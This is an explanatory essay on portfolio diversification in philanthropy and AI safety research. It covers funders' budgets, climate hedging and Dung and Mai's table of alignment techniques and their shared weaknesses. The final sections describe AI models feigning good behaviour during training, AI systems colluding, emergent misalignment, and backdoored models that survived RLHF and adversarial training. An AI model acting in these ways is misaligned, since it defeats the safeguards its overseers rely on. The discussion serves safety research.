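In year 1, a funder who keeps the budgets fixed chooses 2 units of animal welfare over 10 units of health, which makes sense only if a unit of animal welfare is worth at least 5 units of health. In year 2, the same funder chooses 5 units of health over 6 of animal welfare, which makes sense only if a unit of animal welfare is worth at most 0.83 units of health. These inconsistent choices waste money. If the funder moves $1 million from animals to health in year 1 and $1 million back in year 2, health gains 10 units and loses 5, while animals lose 2 and gain 6, so both causes end up ahead with the same total spending each year.

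The objection is powerful because it does not require a common scale for comparing benefits to hens with benefits to children. Even a funder who thinks the two cannot be compared should want both to benefit more.

One answer is to let the staff responsible for each worldview trade with each other. For example, the health team could borrow $1 million in year 1 and repay it in year 2. Sempere called such solutions hacks, because the exchange rate would depend on how well or how stubbornly each side negotiated. He preferred to estimate the relative value of work in different causes and then equalise the value of the next dollar across causes and years. But he thought such estimation was advanced only for global health and similar causes, and very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future.

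This waste comes more from fixed budgets than from worldviews. A funder with only one cause would also waste money by spending the same amount in good years and bad ones, and could fix this by saving or borrowing against its own later budgets. Loans between worldviews are riskier. If the staff working on AI became more alarmed every year, they might keep borrowing and never repay. Separate budgets exist partly to protect the other causes in case one worldview turns out to be badly wrong. Charities also need a fairly steady income to hire and keep people. A funder therefore has to forgo some of the gains Sempere identified to keep this protection and stability, but it could capture the largest gains without losing either. Open Philanthropy had a principle to that effect, which Sempere quotes and finds inelegant. It would give up a modest amount of good by one worldview's standard for an unusually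 large amount by another's.

### Where the money goes

Coefficient Giving's budgets have changed a great deal. In December 2025, it allocated $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, which it expected to "roughly equalize GiveWell's bar and ours". A funder's bar is the lowest cost-effectiveness at which it would still fund a grant. Seven months later, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) described the $1 billion as a one-off surge. But Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, brought the three-year total to $4.5 billion, while noting that more funding lowers the cost-effectiveness of the last grants.

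Spending on AI has grown as quickly, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by about September |

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts the total for 2025, the latest full year with a published figure, at over $1 billion. The AI work in the table therefore made up at most 35% of the total and biosecurity about 6%, which left more than half for other causes. For 2026, AI and GiveWell's recommendations each have about $1 billion in planned commitments, although only $373 million of GiveWell's had become grants by the end of November. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to the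 AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025.

In 2016, Karnofsky expected strongly diminishing returns from giving much more than tens of millions of dollars a year to a cause like AI risk. Spending is now more than ten times that level, and Coefficient Giving reports that its main constraint is staff time, not a lack of good projects. Karnofsky may have been right about 2016, when the field was tiny. Since then, grants have trained researchers and built organisations that can use more money, and progress in AI has made more kinds of safety research possible. Funders therefore need to update their estimates of how quickly a cause's returns diminish.

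The growth also supports one of Karnofsky's practical reasons for diversifying, which is option value. A funder that already has staff and contacts in several causes can expand quickly in whichever comes to look best. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, admits in the 2025 letter to initially doubting that AI risk was as important or tractable as colleagues thought. Open Philanthropy had funded the field since 2015 anyway, so it had a decade of experience to draw on when Berger's view changed.

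Another practical reason to divide money is to learn whether the funder's judgement is good. If a funder backs ten causes that each have an independent 10% chance of a major success, it has a 65% chance of at least one. If it backs only one cause, it will probably see no major success even if its judgement is excellent, so neither it nor anyone else can tell whether it chose well. Karnofsky thought this benefit was limited, because ten is a small number of bets and the same people choose them all using similar reasoning.

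The letter says the general aim is to equalise the value of the next dollar "within and sometimes across cause areas". This is close to what Sempere recommended, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that worldviews share no common scale. The word "sometimes" allows for both, and Berger acknowledges that some budget decisions between worldviews are still zero-sum.

### 80,000 Hours chooses one cause

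80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, has instead concentrated on AI. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but had continued to cover many others. It now planned little or no research into careers unrelated to AI, though its existing articles would stay online.

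80,000 Hours described its decision to focus on AGI as "taking a bet" that might not pay off but was right in expectation. It reasoned that AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, that laws and norms for it were not yet set, and that the organisation had too few writers and researchers to cover AI well. The original announcement referred to AGI by 2030. After January 2026, 80,000 Hours changed this to "within the next decade" and said it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, though it gave neither period more than a 50% chance.

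80,000 Hours' decision to focus on AI is compatible with Karnofsky's argument, which exempts anyone highly confident in one cause. 80,000 Hours also allocates staff time rather than money. When its total budget is growing, Coefficient Giving can add a billion dollars to global health without taking it from AI, but a writer who spends a month on an article about nuclear weapons cannot spend that month on AI. The 80,000 Hours job board still lists other kinds of work, though it holds them to a higher bar, because adding those jobs takes little time away from finding jobs in AI.

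80,000 Hours accepted that its choice would leave other causes more neglected. It pointed readers to Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good, which also give career advice, and suggested that someone start a new organisation for careers in biosecurity or nuclear security. It did not conclude that everyone who wants to do the most good should work on AI, since the best career also depends on a person's situation and abilities.

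## When does it matter that AI safety approaches could fail together?

An organisation that has settled on AI safety still has to choose among many research approaches, and nobody knows which will work. Some researchers borrow the investor's argument for diversification. If the whole field backs the approach with the highest expected value and that approach fails, the whole field fails. They think individuals may specialise, but the field should spread its people and money across approaches. As a warning, they cite the years when much of the field worked on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and few people studied the safety of other kinds of deep learning.

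One objection is that investors diversify to reduce variance, while people working on AI safety want to reduce the probability of a catastrophe. On that view, they should ask what each person is best at, what the field would learn from trying an approach, and whether each additional researcher adds more or less than the last. Each might add more, because a lone researcher gets little done and a half-finished safety method may be useless. In that case, the field should put everyone on the most promising approach.

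The objection is right that aversion to variance makes no difference if the only two outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe, since cautious and risk-neutral people both prefer the lower probability of catastrophe. But correlation can change that probability, so it may matter even to someone who doesn't care about variance.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which was still on the AI developer's website in July 2026, also describes a "portfolio approach" to research across three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, making AI safe is achievable but takes a great deal of work. In the pessimistic one, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, so nobody should build it.

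Anthropic wanted both better ways of making AI safe and better ways of finding out how safe it is. The second kind of research becomes more important if the first fails, because it could provide the evidence needed to persuade the world to stop AI development. A model that passes very hard safety tests might be safe, or it might be behaving safely only during the tests. Anthropic hoped to tell these cases apart through interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. A risk-neutral funder could support both kinds of research for this reason, since they are most useful in different circumstances.

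### When one success is enough

Suppose a funder has two units of money and two approaches, A and B. One unit gives A a 30% chance of success, or B a 20% chance. Two units give A a 36% chance.

If the two approaches address separate dangers of equal size, their benefits add up. Funding both produces 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 successes on average, compared with 0.36 from putting everything into A. Correlation changes neither figure. The funder should split the money because A has diminishing returns.

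Now suppose both approaches deal with the same danger, and one success is enough to remove it. The funder then wants to maximise the chance that at least one works:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The last term depends on how often the two succeed together.

| | Average number of successes | Chance that at least one succeeds | Chance that both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit each, A and B never succeed together | 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
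| One unit each, A and B independent | 0.5 | 44% | 6% |
| One unit each, B succeeds only when A does | 0.5 | 30% | 20% |
| Both units to A | 0.36 | 36% | 0% |

Concentrating on A beats splitting only in the case where B never succeeds without A. In general, giving the second unit to A adds 6 percentage points to the chance of success, while giving it to B adds the chance that B succeeds and A fails. B is therefore the better choice as long as fewer than 70% of its successes coincide with A's, which means a correlation below about 0.44.

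If A's returns did not diminish, correlation would not affect the decision. Two units spent on A would give a 60% chance of success, while splitting the money would give at most 50%.

Correlated failure may be why returns diminish. Suppose each unit given to A pays for a separate project with a 30% chance of success. If two such projects were independent, A's overall chance would be 51%, and the funder could ignore B. A chance of only 36% implies that the projects have a correlation of 0.71, perhaps because they rely on the same assumption. A funder who sees that extra money for an approach achieves little should ask whether the projects it supports are too alike.

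The last column of the table matters when the funder needs both projects to succeed. For instance, A might be a safety method and B a campaign for a law that makes companies use it. Giving everything to A would then achieve nothing. Splitting would have a 6% chance of success if the projects were independent and a 20% chance if B succeeded only when A did, so a positive correlation helps. People who want AI safety work on many fronts often have this case in mind, since a working method is little use if it costs too much or no company adopts it. Their argument is a good one for projects that need each other, but backup plans call for a negative correlation.

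### Climate grants for when other plans fail

Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs commit part of their wealth to good causes, looks for climate projects that would be useful if other plans failed. *A guide to the changing landscape of high-impact climate philanthropy* (Ackva, Sandkühler and Buxton-Walsh, 2021) calls this policy "robust diversification", which means combining projects whose uncertainties are negatively correlated and giving special weight to the worst possible futures.

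The policy depends on the fact that climate damage rises faster than temperature. In one model that Ackva and colleagues use, damage is about five times as high at 3°C of warming as at 1.5°C, and about eight times as high at 6°C as at 3°C. They also give a simplified example with invented probabilities.

| | 3°C of warming | 6°C of warming |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream low-carbon technologies succeed | 40% | 10% |
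| Mainstream low-carbon technologies fail | 10% | 40% |

Mainstream technologies, such as wind and solar power, fail in half of these cases. But if damage is eight times as high at 6°C, the cases where they fail account for 73% of the expected damage. Suppose one project would cut damage by 1% only if mainstream technologies failed, and another would cut it by 1% only if they succeeded. The first would prevent 2.75 times as much damage on average as the second, so a risk-neutral funder should prefer it at the same price.

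When each degree of warming does more damage than the last, a second success is worth less than the first, which is a milder version of the case where one success is enough. Suppose the world is heading for 5°C of warming, damage equals the square of the warming, and two projects each have a 50% chance of preventing 1°C. The first success reduces damage from 25 to 16, a gain of 9, and a second adds only 7. The projects prevent 9 units of damage if exactly one is sure to succeed, an average of 8.5 if they are independent, and an average of 8 if they succeed or fail together. Negative correlation helps, but in this example it helps much less than choosing projects that work in the worst futures.

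Founders Pledge applied the idea by funding both clean-energy innovation and efforts to avoid carbon lock-in, which happens when countries build coal plants, steelworks and other long-lived assets that commit them to decades of emissions. If owners can't easily replace or refit these assets, new technology does less good, but preventing their construction does more. Similarly, grants for removing carbon dioxide from the air hedge against slow progress in cutting emissions.

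It is hard to be sure that such projects fail for different reasons. In the discussion of *Uncorrelated Bets*, a Founders Pledge representative cited the climate grants as evidence that some grant-makers already think about correlation. A critic replied that all the grants were based on the assumption that donors should limit climate change rather than help people adapt to it, for example with cheap air conditioning. The representative was open to funding adaptation if good options appeared, and mentioned hardier crops, but doubted that they were especially neglected.

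Dependence on political support was a more serious shared weakness. *Robust to Risk* (Ackva, Yang and colleagues, 2025) admits that Founders Pledge had concentrated on technological risks and began investing heavily in protection against political ones only in 2023. In July 2025, the United States repealed most of its tax credits for wind, solar and electric vehicles, but kept those for "clean firm" power, meaning low-carbon sources such as nuclear that can run at any time. Climate policy was under attack in the European Union too. Ackva and colleagues conclude that dividing money evenly between the US and the EU does little to reduce risk when both face similar political opposition. Markowitz had made the same point about a portfolio of sixty railway securities.

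These grants are large enough for the question to matter. Ackva, who leads the climate work, reports that Founders Pledge disbursed nearly $40 million in 2025 and planned to disburse at least as much in 2026.

### Safeguards with a common weakness

Defence in depth is the clearest example in AI safety of the idea that one success is enough. It means using several safeguards, each meant to prevent disaster even if the others fail. Nuclear power stations use it, and OpenAI lists it among its safety principles.

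Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the risk of all safeguards failing together depends on how correlated their failures are. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, that chance is 10%, and having ten safeguards gives no more protection than having one.

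Even a weak correlation can remove most of the benefit of having several safeguards. Suppose each of ten safeguards fails 10% of the time overall, there is a 1% chance of some condition that defeats all ten, and they otherwise fail independently. The correlation between any two is only 0.09, but all ten fail together about 1% of the time. That is 100 million times as often as if they were independent, and about as often as a single safeguard with a 1% failure rate would fail.

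Portfolio theory needs correlations only between pairs of assets, but correlations between pairs of safeguards are not enough to calculate the chance that all ten fail at once. Developers therefore also need to look for conditions that could make every safeguard fail at the same time.

### Which alignment techniques overlap?

Dung and Mai looked for such conditions by comparing seven alignment techniques, which are methods for ensuring that AI systems do not cause harm:

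- RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model to give the kinds of answer that people rate highly.
- RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) replaces some or all of the human ratings with ratings from an AI that follows written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.
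- Debate has two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and then strengthens or weakens them.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own.
- Iterated amplification has a person split a hard task into easier parts for AIs to do, then trains a more capable AI on the results and repeats the process.

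They then judged whether each technique was vulnerable to each of seven conditions. One of these is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in many other situations. In the table, "yes" means they judged the technique vulnerable. RLAIF and weak-to-strong training share a column because Dung and Mai gave them identical answers.

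| Condition | RLHF | RLAIF and weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't or can't pay the extra cost of safety | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Models learn early in development to feign good behaviour | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
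| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Emergent misalignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Models apply their safety training in dangerous ways in new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training are vulnerable to almost all the same conditions. All three build on the usual way of training language models, and all three need accurate evaluations of a model's work. The five conditions that threaten RLHF also threaten the other two, which are also vulnerable to collusion. If these assessments are right, a developer already using RLHF gains no protection against any of the seven conditions by adding either of the others. This resembles the earlier case where B succeeds only when A does.

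Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Debate might expose a model that is only pretending to be safe, while representation engineering does not require a human judge to follow the argument. Only dangerous generalisation, the last row of the table, clearly threatens both, and it threatens every other technique except Scientist AI. Dung and Mai therefore recommend more research on generalisation and on combining debate with ordinary training methods. They knew of no highly capable general-purpose system that used debate, so the pair is a promising research project but not yet a tested defence.

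The table records two researchers' judgements, which they call exploratory, and contains no measured correlations. A "yes" means only that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition. Two techniques with identical answers might still fail on different occasions, and some of the seven conditions may be far more likely than others.

Some of the judgements are also inconsistent. Dung and Mai's table lists neither deception nor collusion as a weakness of iterated amplification, but they warn in the text that AIs working on different parts of a task might do both. In their discussion, they also treat deception as the only weakness of representation engineering, although their table and earlier analysis include dangerous generalisation. The second inconsistency matters more because it determines whether their favoured pair of techniques shares a weakness.

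There is some experimental evidence of joint failure. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on models with a backdoor, a hidden tendency to misbehave when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Training on examples of good behaviour, RLHF and adversarial training (which uses inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour) could not reliably remove the backdoor, even in combination. The experiment shows that several standard methods can fail to fix the same problem, but not how often this happens in practice.

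Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as existing methods. Suppose the current safeguards fail 10% of the time. A new technique that also fails 10% of the time, but always on the same occasions, leaves the chance that everything fails at 10%. One that fails half the time, independently of the current safeguards, cuts it to 5%.

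Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the most unusual weaknesses of the techniques in the table, but companies are also the least likely to fund them. Dung and Mai expect Scientist AI to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and iterated amplification needs a great deal of human work. A private company that adopted either could fall behind its competitors, so Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects may be better placed to develop them. Such research could be valuable even if nobody uses it immediately, because developers could switch to one of these methods if their current ones began to fail.
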